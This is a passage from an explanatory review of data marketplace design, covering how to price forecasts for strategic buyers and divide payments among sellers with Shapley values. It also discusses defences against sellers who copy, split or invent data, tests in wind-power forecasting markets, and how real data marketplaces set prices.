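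These guarantees cover posted prices, so the 2019 design would need its own proof. Degradation gives it some protection because linear degradation has, on average, the same effect as a posted price drawn at random between zero and the market price. It therefore makes some lies costly, as the random prices above do. If the market price is 6 and the company values accuracy at 5, bidding 3 costs it 0.33 in the current round. Under a posted price of 6, the same bid would cost nothing, because the company would not buy anyway. Degradation does not discourage a buyer from lowering a high bid to the market price, but keeping the price secret does.

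Raul Castro Fernandez designed defences specifically for data markets in *Protecting Data Markets from Strategic Buyers* (2022). One defence makes low bidders wait. According to Zhang and colleagues, the waiting period depends on a prediction of when a low bidder's bids will become competitive, and it should not harm honest buyers. Another defence adds noise to the posted price to make it harder for buyers to guess from past bids. More noise protects better but moves the price further from the one that would earn the most.

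Setting a separate price for each kind of task would make manipulation easier. If only three companies forecast demand for winter coats, each supplies a third of the evidence for that price. Companies could also misdescribe their tasks as a kind with a lower price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers the general problem of buyers who misreport the features that determine their price. Standard pricing methods then charge too little, and more data do not correct the error. One remedy is for the seller to begin with random prices that do not depend on the reported features, so that buyers have no reason to misreport them while the seller is learning. The seller can then allow for misreporting when it starts to use the features.

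## Paying sellers who can copy their data

Once a buyer has paid, the operator must divide the money among the sellers. One simple way is to credit each seller with the accuracy the forecast would lose without its feature. This method, called leave-one-out, treats every seller as if it had joined last.

Suppose two shops, A and B, offer identical foot-traffic counts, and a third seller, C, offers a calendar of local sales. The counts alone improve a forecast by 6 points, the calendar alone by 1, and the two together by 9. A and B get no credit, because the forecast is just as accurate with only one shop's counts as with both. C gets credit for 3 points, although most of the improvement comes from the counts.

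The method gives too much credit, rather than too little, when datasets complement each other. If the counts and the calendar added nothing alone but 9 points together, removing either would lose all 9. With one seller of each, the operator would owe credit for 18 points after selling 9.

### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley proposed a better rule in the 1950s. The operator imagines the sellers joining one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average contribution. Three sellers can join in six orders:

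| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 |

The averages are the sellers' Shapley values. They add up to 9, so dividing each by 9 gives that seller's share of the money. For M sellers, the formula for seller m is

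Shapley value = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ G(T with m) − G(T) ]

The sum covers every group T of sellers other than m, |T| is the number of sellers in T, and G(T) is the gain from a model trained on T's features. The factor in the first bracket is the chance that exactly the sellers in T come before m in a random order.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It pays out all the money, pays interchangeable sellers equally, and pays nothing to a seller whose data never help. When two tasks are added together, each seller's credit is also the sum of its credits for the separate tasks.

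### How many orders to sample

Calculating the values exactly would require training a model for every possible group of sellers, which is infeasible with 50 sellers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimate the values from random orderings of the sellers. For each ordering, the operator trains one model on the features that come before a seller's and another with that seller's feature added. It then averages the differences in accuracy over K orderings.

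Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random numbers, says how large K has to be. If every contribution lies between 0 and 1, the chance that one seller's estimate is off by more than ε is at most

2 exp(−2Kε²)

The chance that any of M estimates is off by that much is at most M times as large. To keep it below δ, the operator needs

K ≥ log(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

The published proof misprints the inequality, with K dividing the exponent instead of multiplying it. As printed, it implies that the estimates become less reliable as the operator draws more orders. The number of draws in the theorem, M log(2/δ) / (2ε²), is sufficient but wasteful. For 50 sellers, an error of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem's formula gives about 36,900 orders, while the correct formula gives 1,521.

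The operator can also use each order for all the sellers by adding their features one at a time and recording each change in accuracy. Even so, 1,521 orders of 50 sellers require training about 75,000 models. Agarwal and colleagues suggest doing this offline, since the buyer does not have to wait until the sellers are paid.

An error of 0.05 is five percentage points of gain, which is large when all the data together might add only eight. If extra data never reduces the gain, no contribution can exceed the total gain, and the same 1,521 orders keep each error below 5 per cent of the money to be divided. But 50 sellers get 2 per cent each on average, so the operator would want an error well below 1 per cent, and even 1 per cent requires 25 times as many orders. Real errors should be smaller than this worst case, because most contributions are far below the maximum.

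### Why copying pays

If A and B are the only sellers, each gets half the money. If A lists its counts again under another name, the operator sees three identical features and gives each a third, so A collects 2/3. With nine extra copies, A would collect 10/11. B can respond with copies of its own. If both shops list equally many, each is back to half, but the operator has far more models to train.

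*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that the problem is general. If data have diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing once the original is present, a seller paid under Shapley's rule never earns less by listing one copy.

In the paper's example, a seller with two rivals adds 3 if it joins first, 2 on average if it joins second and 1 if it joins last, so its Shapley value is 2. If it also lists a copy, only the earlier of its two listings adds anything in any joining order. That listing tends to join sooner than a single listing would, when contributions are larger, so the seller's total rises to 2.33. More copies bring the total closer to 3, the amount the data adds alone.

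When datasets are worth more together than separately, coming early is a disadvantage, so copying lowers a seller's payment, but splitting a dataset can raise it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give the example of two sellers whose data are useless apart, so each gets half the payment. If one seller splits its data between two accounts, and the model needs both parts and the rival's data, each of the three accounts gets a third. The seller with two accounts again collects 2/3. No rule that pays every account its exact Shapley value can prevent this.

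Han and colleagues also examine the Banzhaf value, which averages a seller's contribution over all groups of other sellers, giving every group the same weight. A seller who adds one copy of its data receives the same total payment as before, while adding two copies cuts the total to three-quarters and adding three cuts it to half. However, Banzhaf values need not add up to the money available. If ten honest shops offered identical counts, each would get 1/512 of the money, and the operator would distribute less than 2 per cent of it. Scaling the payments up to distribute everything would make copying profitable again.

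### A penalty for similarity

Agarwal and colleagues keep the Shapley value but reduce it for features that resemble others:

share = Shapley value × exp(−λ × total similarity to the other features)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and exact copies score 1. If λ is log 2, each exact copy elsewhere in the market halves a feature's share. This is the smallest λ that deters copying in markets of every size, because a seller that lists one copy is paid for twice as many features.

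Here is what happens to two identical shops when one of them lists a copy:

| Rule | Copier's total | Rival's total | Undistributed after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/3 | none |
| With penalty, λ = log 2 | 1/4 → 1/6 | 1/4 → 1/12 | 3/4 |
| With penalty, then rescaled to sum to one | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/3 | none |

The penalty makes the rule robust to replication, so a seller gains nothing by offering copies. But the rule leaves half the money undistributed even when both shops are honest. The copier also loses only a third of its income while its rival loses two-thirds, so a shop that wanted to drive its rival out of the market might still find copying worthwhile.

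Ohrimenko and colleagues object that the penalty reduces payments to honest sellers. The reduction is drastic in larger markets. Nine honest shops with identical counts would together receive 1/256 of the money. If 50 equally useful shops each had a similarity of 0.5 to every other, they would together receive less than a ten-millionth of the money. A lower λ would increase payments to honest sellers but could make copying profitable.

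Payments also depend on how similarity is measured. Agarwal and colleagues suggest cosine similarity, which treats two series as vectors and compares their directions. Suppose two shops' weekly counts are unrelated, but both average 50,000 visitors with a standard deviation of 10,000. Their cosine similarity is about 0.96 because all the numbers are large and positive. The operator should subtract each series' average first. But an operator that keeps the undistributed money profits from a measure that makes unrelated data look alike.

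### Why some money has to stay undistributed

Agarwal and colleagues prove that when sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the money and be robust to replication. Their proof compares a market where A, B and C are separate shops with identical counts to one where A and B are the only shops and A has listed its counts twice. An operator that does not know who owns each series sees the same three series in both markets.

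A rule that pays out everything and treats identical features equally gives each of the three features a third. That is fair if three separate shops sell them, but if one is A's copy of its own feature, A gets 2/3 instead of the 1/2 it would get without copying.

This argument depends on equal treatment. An operator could instead give all the money for identical counts to whichever shop listed them first. That would distribute all the money and leave later copies with nothing, but an honest shop that listed second would also earn nothing. Verifying identities is more promising. If the operator knows that two accounts belong to A, it can treat them as one seller and pay A half. That should be practical for shops on a high street, though a company can still set up subsidiaries.

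### Altered copies

The guarantee against copying covers only exact copies. Take nine sellers with identical features and λ equal to log 2. If one lists an exact copy, its total falls by 10 per cent. Suppose instead that it lists an altered version that is just as useful for the forecast but has a similarity of 0.9 to the nine originals. By the same formula, its total rises by about 32 per cent:

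0.9 × (2^−0.9 + 2^−0.1) ≈ 1.32

The factor 0.9 appears because ten features now share the credit instead of nine. The penalty on the original is slightly larger than before, while the penalty on the altered version is much smaller than it would be for an exact copy. Each of the other eight sellers loses about half its income.

The seller would earn even more by withdrawing the original and offering only the altered version. Its income would then rise by 74 per cent without any copying.

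Such alterations can be easy to make. If the operator uses cosine similarity without subtracting averages, a shop can subtract 50,000 from every weekly count. A linear regression with a constant term forecasts equally well from the new counts, but in the example above the change lowers their similarity to an identical rival's unaltered counts from 1 to about 0.2. If the operator does subtract averages, the shop can cube its counts instead. The cubes are less similar to the original counts, but a decision tree can learn the same splits from them because it uses only the order of the values.

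### Grouping similar data

Burnat and Davidson group similar data into clusters instead of penalising it. The operator keeps a limited set of representative data from each cluster, calculates Shapley values for the clusters, and divides each cluster's payment among the accounts that contributed to it. Copies that fall in the same cluster as the original don't increase the cluster's value, and the operator can still pay out all the money.

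A test of the method used eight simulated sellers, each with 60 labelled examples for training a classifier. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a seller that duplicated examples and spread its data over several accounts earned 1.74 times what it would have earned honestly. With clustering, it earned 0.96 times the honest amount. The results were the same when the duplicates were slightly altered.

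Clustering did not help when the seller split its data among three accounts without copying anything. The seller's income was 1.60 times the honest level without clustering and 1.61 times with it. No example in one account resembled those in another, so clustering by similarity could not link the accounts to the same owner.

The operator also has to decide how similar two items must be to count as copies. In tests on small photographs, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95 worked well. For news articles, the same threshold missed the altered copies, and the cheating seller earned 1.78 times its honest income. A threshold of 0.90 worked for both. If the threshold is too low, the operator merges honest sellers' data by mistake. In the simulated market with a threshold of 0.85, a seller who split its data earned 1.84 times its honest income, more than with no defence.

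Clustering has the same problem when sellers are anonymous, because the operator still needs to know who owns each feature. If A lists its counts twice, under two accounts, and B lists the same counts once, all three features belong in one cluster. Dividing the cluster's payment equally among accounts again gives A 2/3.

A fee for each account would discourage both copying and splitting, but it might have to be very high. With 50 identical sellers, a seller who adds one copy raises their share from 2 to 3.92 per cent. A flat fee large enough to remove this gain would take 96 per cent of an honest seller's earnings.

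### Making every copy pay for a model

In the market of Ohrimenko and colleagues, every participant both sells data and buys a model, so a seller who enters a copy of its data as another participant must pay for another model. Suppose two hospitals can each train a model that is 70 per cent accurate, their combined data give 90 per cent, and each pays $1,000 per percentage point of improvement. Each owes $20,000. Because they contributed equally, each also receives $20,000 and breaks even.

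If one hospital registers a second time with the same data and task, it owes $40,000, and the total payments rise to $60,000. The market splits this total using a Shapley value that counts both the joint model's accuracy and the improvement each participant receives. The hospital's two accounts get $32,000 between them, so it loses $8,000 by copying.

Ohrimenko and colleagues tested the rule with two participants who were training a model to recognise three handwritten digits. One participant added as many as four copies of itself. The copier's combined share grew with each copy when Shapley values were based on accuracy alone, but stayed equal to the honest participant's share under the new rule. In a separate test, ten participants each supplied images of one digit. Adding as many as 50 copies of one participant's images reduced overall accuracy only slightly, which supported the assumption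 that copies hardly affect the model.

The proof that copying never pays assumes that data become more useful as the collection grows, the reverse of diminishing returns. The researchers note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the hospital example works without it. A more serious weakness is that the proof also assumes a copy brings the same task as the original. A hospital could register its copy with a task so easy that either hospital's data solve it perfectly. The copy would owe nothing, because its model could not improve. Under the market's formula, the copier in the two-hospital example would then end up about $3,800 ahead.

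The market also excludes sellers who do not need a model. A shop with foot-traffic counts and nothing to predict could not take part.

### Sellers who misstate their costs

Unlike Agarwal and colleagues, Fan and colleagues study sellers with private costs, such as the expense of preparing data or the loss of privacy. Each seller reports its cost, and the operator chooses how much data to use from each seller to maximise the buyers' benefit minus the reported costs.

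Neither the leave-one-out method nor the Shapley value makes honest reporting a seller's best strategy. In a simulation with one buyer and three sellers, a seller whose true cost was 5 did best by reporting a cost of 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments.

An invented example shows why a seller can profit by exaggerating. A seller's data cost $30 a record, and the buyer values accuracy at $1,000 a point. If the seller is honest, the operator uses 60 of the seller's records and 40 from a rival, and the forecast improves by 10 points. Without the seller, the operator would use more of the rival's records, and the forecast would improve by 7 points. The leave-one-out payment for the 3-point difference is $3,000, and the seller keeps $1,200 after costs.

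If the seller exaggerates its cost, the operator takes 40 records from it and 50 from the rival, for an improvement of 9.5 points. The seller is paid only $500 less because the rival's extra records make up much of the difference. The seller's costs fall by $600, so it is $100 better off.

Fan and colleagues remove the incentive to exaggerate with a payment that mirrors Myerson's rule for charging buyers:

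payment = reported cost × data used + ∫ data used at cost u du, for u from the reported cost upwards

Under this rule, the operator pays for each record the highest reported cost at which it would still have used that record. Suppose each record costs the seller $30, and the operator would use 60 records at any reported cost up to $40, 40 records between $40 and $50, and none above $50. If the seller honestly reports $30, it receives $50 for each of 40 records and $40 for each of the other 20. That totals $2,800, of which $1,000 is profit. If it reports $45, it sells only 40 records for $2,000, and its profit falls to $800.

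Fan and colleagues prove that no other rule can pay sellers less while keeping them honest and protecting them from losses. When data have diminishing returns, they can also divide the cost among the buyers so that no buyer pays more than the data are worth to them. They know of no way to do this for datasets that are worth more together than apart.

All this requires the operator to know how much each buyer gains. If buyers' values and sellers' costs are both private, no mechanism can guarantee all four of honest reports, voluntary participation, no deficit and the best possible use of the data. Buyers in the 2019 design already have private values, so if sellers' private costs were added, the operator would have to accept some missed trades or find a subsidy.

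### Invented data

Sellers who have to pay to collect data may be tempted to make it up. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a market where buyers want to know the average of some measurement and sellers can take measurements at a known cost. Buying all the data from the seller with the lowest cost would be cheapest, but then nobody could tell whether that seller had made it up.

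The broker therefore asks the cheapest seller for all but one of the measurements and the second-cheapest for the last one. It adjusts each seller's pay by

d × (expected squared gap − actual squared gap)

where the gap is the difference between the two sellers' averages. The expected squared gap is what chance alone would produce if both were honest, so an honest seller's adjustment averages zero. Buyers' prices change in the same way, so the broker always pays out exactly what it collects.

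The number d equals c·N²/σ², where c is the cost of one measurement, N is the number requested from that seller and σ² is the variance of the measurements. A seller who takes n measurements spends c·n and expects to lose d·σ²/n because of its own sampling error. The sum of the two is smallest when n equals N, so the seller does best by taking exactly the number requested.

This formula's weakness is that payments can vary enormously. Suppose a measurement costs $1 and the broker asks the cheapest seller for 99 measurements. The standard deviation of that seller's pay is about $14,000, for $99 of work, and sometimes the seller would owe the broker thousands of dollars. If two sellers have the same costs and take 50 measurements each, the standard deviation is only about $140.

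Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is best for each seller if the other is honest, but no payment rule can make collecting data best whatever the others do. If nobody else collects data, a seller can invent plausible measurements for free. Two sellers could also agree on an invented average, and a single seller who controls both accounts could do the same alone.

This check would be hard to combine with the similarity penalty, because the check rewards sellers whose data agree, while the penalty reduces their pay. The check also relies on both sellers measuring the same thing. Two honest shops can report different foot traffic, so a gap between their averages is weak evidence that either shop invented its counts.

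### Minimum payments

The 2019 design uses every seller's data for every buyer. An operator that instead chose datasets for each buyer could leave out a seller whose data were as good as anyone's. If two datasets are interchangeable and 100 buyers would each pay $1,000 for a forecast based on either, the operator collects $100,000 whether it uses only one seller's data or alternates between the two. Using only one seller's data gives that seller all the money, while alternating gives each seller $50,000.

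In *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury (2026) propose guaranteeing each seller a minimum payment and then maximising revenue. They prove that the best allocation is NP-hard to find, even with one type of buyer and the same minimum for every seller. For data with diminishing returns, they give a fast method that guarantees a fraction of both the maximum revenue and each seller's minimum. This fraction shrinks as the number of sellers grows, roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of that number, so a seller promised $1,000 might receive much less.

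Joseph and colleagues leave strategic behaviour to future work, including whether sellers would honestly report the minimum they need. If the operator could not verify identities, a seller could copy their data into extra accounts and collect a guaranteed payment for each one.

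## Tests in wind-power forecasting and prices in real data markets

Agarwal and colleagues proved theorems about their market but ran no experiments. *Towards Data Markets in Renewable Energy Forecasting* (Gonçalves, Pinson and Bessa, 2020) was the first to apply the design, adapting it so that wind producers could buy forecasts of their own output based partly on one another's data.

Wind power suits the design unusually well. Wind that reaches one farm now may reach another in an hour, so a neighbour's output figures can improve a short-term forecast. Farms competing in the same electricity market have little reason to share those figures for free. They also know what a bad forecast costs, because they sell electricity in advance and pay for any difference between what they promised and what they delivered. Settling those differences requires metered output, so a farm's record would be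 much harder to falsify than a logistics company's.

### Measuring the gain in euros

In the electricity market that Gonçalves and colleagues model, a producer earns

profit = spot price × electricity generated − cost of the imbalance

The cost of an imbalance depends on its direction. If each megawatt-hour of shortfall costs €10 and each megawatt-hour of surplus costs €15, the producer should promise slightly more than its typical output to make a surplus less likely. The best promise is the 60 per cent quantile of its output, which is the amount that output has a 15/(10 + 15), or 60 per cent, chance of staying below. The costs change from hour to hour, so the producer has to forecast both the costs and the wind.

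The gain, measured in euros, is the extra profit a producer earns by using the market's forecast instead of one from its own local model. This definition fixes two problems with the 2019 one. It accounts for the different costs of shortfalls and surpluses, and it doesn't charge the producer for accuracy it already had.

Each producer both buys and sells data. When a buyer bids below the market price, the operator adds noise to the other producers' data but never to the buyer's own. The operator uses the most recent year of hourly records, fitting the model on the first 8,592 hours and estimating the gain in accuracy on the last 168 (one week). The buyer's payment therefore depends on how much the data would have helped in that week, because the gain for the next hour is not yet known.

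The operator reduces the shares of sellers with similar data, as in the 2019 design, but then rescales all the shares to sum to one. Copying can still lower a seller's income if its rival's data are different, as in an example from Gonçalves and colleagues. If the rival has identical data, the rescaling cancels the penalty because it reduces both shares equally, so copying raises the seller's income. Each producer has only one series to offer, but the researchers acknowledge that two producers could collude by listing the same one.

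### Simulations with three and fifty producers

The first test used three simulated producers. The first producer's output followed this rule:

next output = 0.5 × its own + 0.7 × the second's − 0.1 × the third's + random noise

The second producer's output depended slightly on the third's, and the third's depended only on its own past output. The first producer therefore had the most to gain from other people's data, and the second had the most valuable data to sell.

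Every producer bid €5 for each percentage point by which the market reduced its forecast error, which the researchers measured relative to the range of output. The operator chose among 20 prices from €0.50 to €10, using the learning method of the 2019 design. After 100 rounds, the price had moved close to €5. The second producer received 97.6 per cent of what the first paid, and the third received the other 2.4 per cent. The third gained nothing from the forecasts but still earned money from its data.

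When the three bids differed, the price followed the first producer's bid, whether that was €3 or €7, because the other two gained too little to affect it. In another run, producers with worse local forecasts bid more. The bids were about €1.20, €0.65 and €0.37, and the price settled at €1.

These runs show that the price update and the division of money work as intended when bids are fixed. They do not test whether buyers would bid honestly, and a returning producer whose own bid sets the price has good reason to bid low.

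The second test had 50 simulated producers and two sets of data. In the first set, only a few producers had data that helped anyone else. One producer paid €589 over 150 hours for forecasts worth €1,108 to it, and almost all the money went to the few sellers whose data mattered. The 40 or so producers with nothing useful to buy or sell paid and received less than €2 each. In the second set, many of the series were closely related, so most producers had something to gain. Every producer gained at least €333, and more than 30 gained at least €1,000. These sums assume that a percentage point is worth €5.

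### Six regions of the Nordic electricity market

For the third test, Gonçalves and colleagues used real wind output and prices from Nord Pool, a power exchange that serves several northern European countries. They treated each of four Swedish and two Danish regions as a single producer. The operator could charge between 5 and 70 cents for each euro of gain, and every region bid 50 cents. The test period ran from 1 January to 12 October 2017.

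| Region | Extra electricity revenue | Paid for forecasts | Received for data | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE1 | €5,303 | €783 | €3,030 | €7,550 |
| SE2 | €1,907 | €2,233 | €1,758 | €1,432 |
| SE3 | €13,668 | €1,042 | €2,048 | €14,674 |
| SE4 | €27,393 | €2,501 | €1,429 | €26,321 |
| DK1 | €15,609 | €2,271 | €4,471 | €17,809 |
| DK2 | €48,883 | €1,798 | €2,292 | €49,377 |
| All six | €112,763 | €10,628 | €15,028 | €117,163 |

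Buyers paid about 9 per cent of what they gained, far less than the 50 per cent they had offered. Eastern Denmark (DK2) and southern Sweden (SE4) made two-thirds of the gains. The wind there comes mostly from the west, so output in western Denmark (DK1) gives early warning of changes in theirs. DK1 earned the most from its data and received 63 per cent of DK2's payments. However, wind direction cannot fully explain these payments, because DK2 received 49 per cent of what DK1 paid.

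SE2 paid €2,233 for forecasts that earned it only €1,907, so it would have been €326 better off selling its data without buying any forecasts. One reason this can happen is that the bill depends on the past week, and data that helped last week may not help in the next hour. The gain formula may also contribute because, as written, it counts every hour in which the market's forecast did worse as a gain of zero, not as a loss. A buyer whose good and bad hours cancelled out would still have a positive measured gain and be billed for it.

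A few extreme hours can also outweigh months of small improvements. DK1's accumulated gains dropped suddenly when shortfalls cost more than €200 per megawatt-hour, although the cost had been below €30 in 99 per cent of past hours. Most one-week windows will contain no such hour.

A more basic problem is that the table shows sellers receiving €4,400 more than buyers paid, although the operator is supposed to pass on exactly what it collects. The paper does not explain the difference. It also lists the percentage of each region's payments that went to each other region. Applying those percentages to the payments gives SE1 about €877 instead of €3,030, and SE4 about €1,893 instead of €1,429. Averaging the percentages over hours with bills of different sizes could explain the mismatches for single regions, but not the surplus in the total. Every region still comes out ahead with the recalculated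 receipts, SE2 by about €1,235, so the main finding holds.

The bids are also odd, because if the gain is extra profit in euros, each euro of gain is worth €1 to the buyer, and an honest buyer should bid €1, not 50 cents. If buyers had bid €1, every bid would have exceeded the highest possible price, and the operator would never have added noise. More generally, once everyone can see the gain in money, a buyer has little private information for an auction to reveal.

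The importance of the data also depends on how much a producer could gain without them. In a separate comparison, the researchers adjusted the target quantile every hour to the expected imbalance costs, instead of always using 60 per cent. This raised the six regions' combined revenue by about €2.66 million, more than 20 times what they gained from one another's data. A producer with a fixed quantile should probably start adjusting it before joining a data market.

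The study uses the total output of regions, which already averages over many wind farms, so the results may not carry over to individual owners. It also assumes that sellers lose nothing by helping competitors forecast, and leaves any such loss to future work.

### Charging for improvement without a market price

Two of the same group's later designs dropped both the market price and the noise. Pinson, Han and Kazempour (2022), in *Regression Markets and Application to Energy Forecasting*, let the buyer choose a type of model, a measure of error and an amount it will pay for each unit of improvement. The buyer then pays

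payment = number of hours × fall in average error × declared willingness to pay

The operator still trains the model and divides the money by Shapley value. The researchers restrict the market to models that are linear in their coefficients. These models can represent many curved relationships and are easy to update as new data arrive.

The buyer pays once for the improvement on the data used to fit the model, and again for the improvement in real forecasts, measured after the outcome is known. The second payment removes much of the problem SE2 had, because the bill falls for the hours in which neighbours' data make forecasts worse.

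The researchers tested the market on nine wind farms in South Carolina, using realistic simulated output from a public database. In one test, they fitted models on 10,000 hours of data and forecast the next 10,000 hours, one hour ahead. Sharing data reduced the mean squared error of these forecasts at every farm, by 8 to 22 per cent.

The first farm offered $0.50 an hour for each percentage point of improvement during fitting and $1.50 during forecasting. It paid $10,856 in total, most of it for the forecasts. One neighbour earned 32 per cent of the money for the fitting period but 22 per cent for the forecasting period. If the operator had used the fitting-period shares for both periods, that neighbour would have received about $2,720 for the forecasts instead of $1,887.

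The sums depend on willingness to pay, which the researchers assumed. The first farm has a capacity of 1.75 megawatts and generates about a third of that on average. At the paper's example price of $40 per megawatt-hour, it earns about $24 an hour, so the 84 cents an hour it paid for better forecasts came to 3.5 per cent of its revenue. The test does not establish what the farm's forecasting errors cost, so it cannot show whether that is a good price. The same caution applies to a seven-year test in which the highest-earning farm received about $200,000 for its data.

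Pinson and colleagues prove that their market is truthful for sellers, meaning that sellers do best by supplying their real data. A seller that adds noise makes the forecast worse and so earns less, apart from chance variation in the measured error. The proof does not cover buyers. A buyer pays its declared amount for every unit of improvement and gets the same forecast whatever it declares, so it does best to declare almost nothing. The 2019 design and a posted price both prevent this, because low bidders get worse forecasts or none.

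The regression market also has no protection against copied data. The researchers suggest that an operator who needs this protection could use the similarity penalty of the 2019 design and accept that some money will not be distributed.

### Letting sellers name a price

Han, Pinson and Kazempour (2022), in *Trading Data for Wind Power Forecasting*, object to the noisy market because noise deprives buyers of useful data and because a price learned from earlier buyers makes the outcome depend on the order in which buyers arrive. They also object that a market where sellers accept any payment ignores what sellers lose by sharing their data.

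Their alternative uses the lasso, a form of regression that charges a penalty for every coefficient in the model. A feature that contributes less than its penalty gets a coefficient of zero and drops out. In the lasso market, the penalty is the seller's payment. Each seller sets a reservation price, and the operator chooses the coefficients that minimise

average squared error + sum of (reservation price × size of coefficient)

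The squared error represents the buyer's financial losses. On the data used to fit the model, the buyer can never be worse off than without the market, because the operator's choice cannot cost it more than keeping its own model's coefficients, setting all the others to zero and paying nothing.

A small example shows how the market divides the benefit. Suppose a neighbour's series is unrelated to the buyer's own data and has a variance of 1. An ordinary regression would give it a coefficient of 10, which would save the buyer €100 an hour. If the seller sets a reservation price of 10, the penalty shrinks the coefficient to 5, so the forecast responds half as strongly to the neighbour's data and saves only €75. The buyer pays the seller 10 × 5 = €50 and keeps €25. At a reservation price of 20, the coefficient falls to zero, so the buyer saves nothing and the seller earns nothing.

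The lasso market therefore removes the noise but still degrades the forecast. The operator could avoid the €25 loss by using the penalty to calculate payments and then refitting the model without it. On the fitting data, this could only help the buyer.

Han and colleagues tested the market on ten days of hourly Nord Pool data, with DK1 as the buyer. As the sellers raised a common reservation price, each seller's income rose to a peak and then fell to zero, as in the example. Sellers might therefore look for the most profitable price instead of stating their true cost of sharing. When the researchers varied the prices of SE1 and SE2 separately, each region earned less as the other became more expensive. If their data had been close substitutes, each should have earned more. The results cover only the fitting period, so they do not show whether buyers would gain from new forecasts.

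Reservation prices are also awkward to set because coefficients depend on units. If a seller reports output in kilowatts instead of megawatts, its coefficient shrinks by a factor of a thousand, and so does its payment if the reservation price stays the same.

### Fixed prices and a buyer's budget

The most recent design in this line is *Budget-constrained Collaborative Renewable Energy Forecasting Market* (Gonçalves, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). A seller names a price for each series and receives it if the model uses the series. The buyer states either a budget or a curve showing how much it would pay for each level of improvement. The operator fits the best model it can for each possible level of spending, estimates the gain, and picks the level that gives the largest gain the buyer is willing to pay for. The design adds no noise and does not use Shapley values, which the researchers consider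 too slow to calculate for markets that trade within the day.

The researchers compared the design with the noisy market on simulated data, with eight useful series for sale at about 10 cents each. Under the design, a buyer with only 50 cents got the five most useful series without added noise, and its forecast error fell by 78 per cent. In the noisy market, the buyer got all the series with noise added, and its error fell by 61 per cent. When the relationship between the data and the outcome was nonlinear, the reductions were 26 and 19 per cent respectively. The size of the advantage depends on how much noise the operator adds, and the researchers chose that amount. With a budget large enough to buy everything useful, the two designs and the lasso market performed almost equally well.

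When two sellers offered redundant series, one for 10 cents and the other for 11, the new market bought only the cheaper one, while the noisy market paid both sellers nearly the same small amount. In the new market, a seller therefore gains nothing by listing its series twice, but two honest sellers with the same data may undercut each other until neither earns much. Payment also no longer reflects contribution. With a large budget, the most useful of the eight series and the least useful both earned 10 cents, although the first contributed about 17 times as much.

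The researchers then ran the market on ten Australian wind zones, with forecasts for the next 24 hours. Each zone bought data from the other nine for 11 months in 2013, at one unit per series. With a budget of 100 units, buyers reduced their forecast error by 14 per cent on average. The error fell by 25 per cent in the best zone and rose slightly in the worst.

The table in Gonçalves and colleagues' paper shows that a budget of 10 units also gave an average improvement of 14 per cent, for less than a fifth of the money, although they describe the gains as smaller. Much of what the richer buyers bought was evidently redundant, so a buyer that understates its budget may lose very little. The researchers prove that sellers do best to supply their true data, but not that buyers will state their true budgets.

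Zone 3's results show that the gain is still hard to estimate beforehand. The operator based its estimates on the past hours most similar to the one it was forecasting, which should work better than using the latest week. Even so, when zone 3 offered to pay only in proportion to its expected improvement, it spent about 95,000 units and its forecasts became 2 per cent worse. It still earned more than it spent, because it received about 106,000 units for its own data.

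In all these tests, the researchers replayed old or simulated data and decided how participants would behave. No producer risked its own money, and nobody tried to cheat.

### What data marketplaces charge for

Real marketplaces price data differently. In *DaDaDa*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the listings of 16,147 data products from nine marketplaces (AWS Data Exchange, Snowflake, Databricks, Datarade and five Chinese exchanges) and found five ways of charging.

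| How the seller charges | Products | Share | Most prices fall between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,706 | 42% | – |
| By negotiation | 4,510 | 28% | not published |
| Subscription | 2,854 | 18% | $100 and $100,000 a year |
| One-off payment | 1,450 | 9% | $10 and $10,000 |
| By usage | 627 | 4% | $0.01 and $100 per use |

None of the five ties the price to how much the data improve a buyer's predictions. Charging by usage comes closest, because a buyer who finds the data helpful will probably use them more. According to *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets*, some sellers on Snowflake charge per query or per row, and the data company Bright Data charges per thousand records. But a query that improves a forecast costs the same as one that doesn't, so the buyer still bears the risk that the data are useless.

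Pricing varies widely between marketplaces. The Zhejiang exchange publishes a price for 99 per cent of its products, while the Shanghai exchange leaves every price to negotiation. On Snowflake, 91 per cent of listed products are free. The researchers chose nine marketplaces from 60 candidates and left out those that were closed to outsiders, specialised in one kind of data or published too little detail, so the percentages describe large general-purpose marketplaces better than the whole trade.

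According to Sun and colleagues, sellers do not price data by results, because the income from a dataset is hard to predict. It differs from one use to the next, and the seller can sell the same data many times. Sellers therefore tend to look at what similar products cost. The researchers trained models to imitate this, using each product's description and details such as its category, coverage and update frequency. The best model explained 83 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the listed price.

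That is less precise than it sounds. Prices vary partly because some are a few cents for one query and others are thousands of dollars for a year's subscription. The model's average error corresponds to a factor of about 2.2, so it might predict $1,000 for a product listed at $450 or $2,200. The listed prices are also only asking prices, and a listing does not show whether anyone bought the product. Asking prices may have little to do with what the data are worth to a particular buyer.

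Numerai, one of the platforms Gonçalves and colleagues reviewed as possible hosts for their wind market, pays for predictions according to their measured performance. It gives data scientists a common dataset, and they stake the platform's cryptocurrency on their forecasts. They earn more of it if they forecast well and lose their stake if they forecast badly. Numerai rewards skill in using shared data, whereas the 2019 market would pay the owners of data that others lack.

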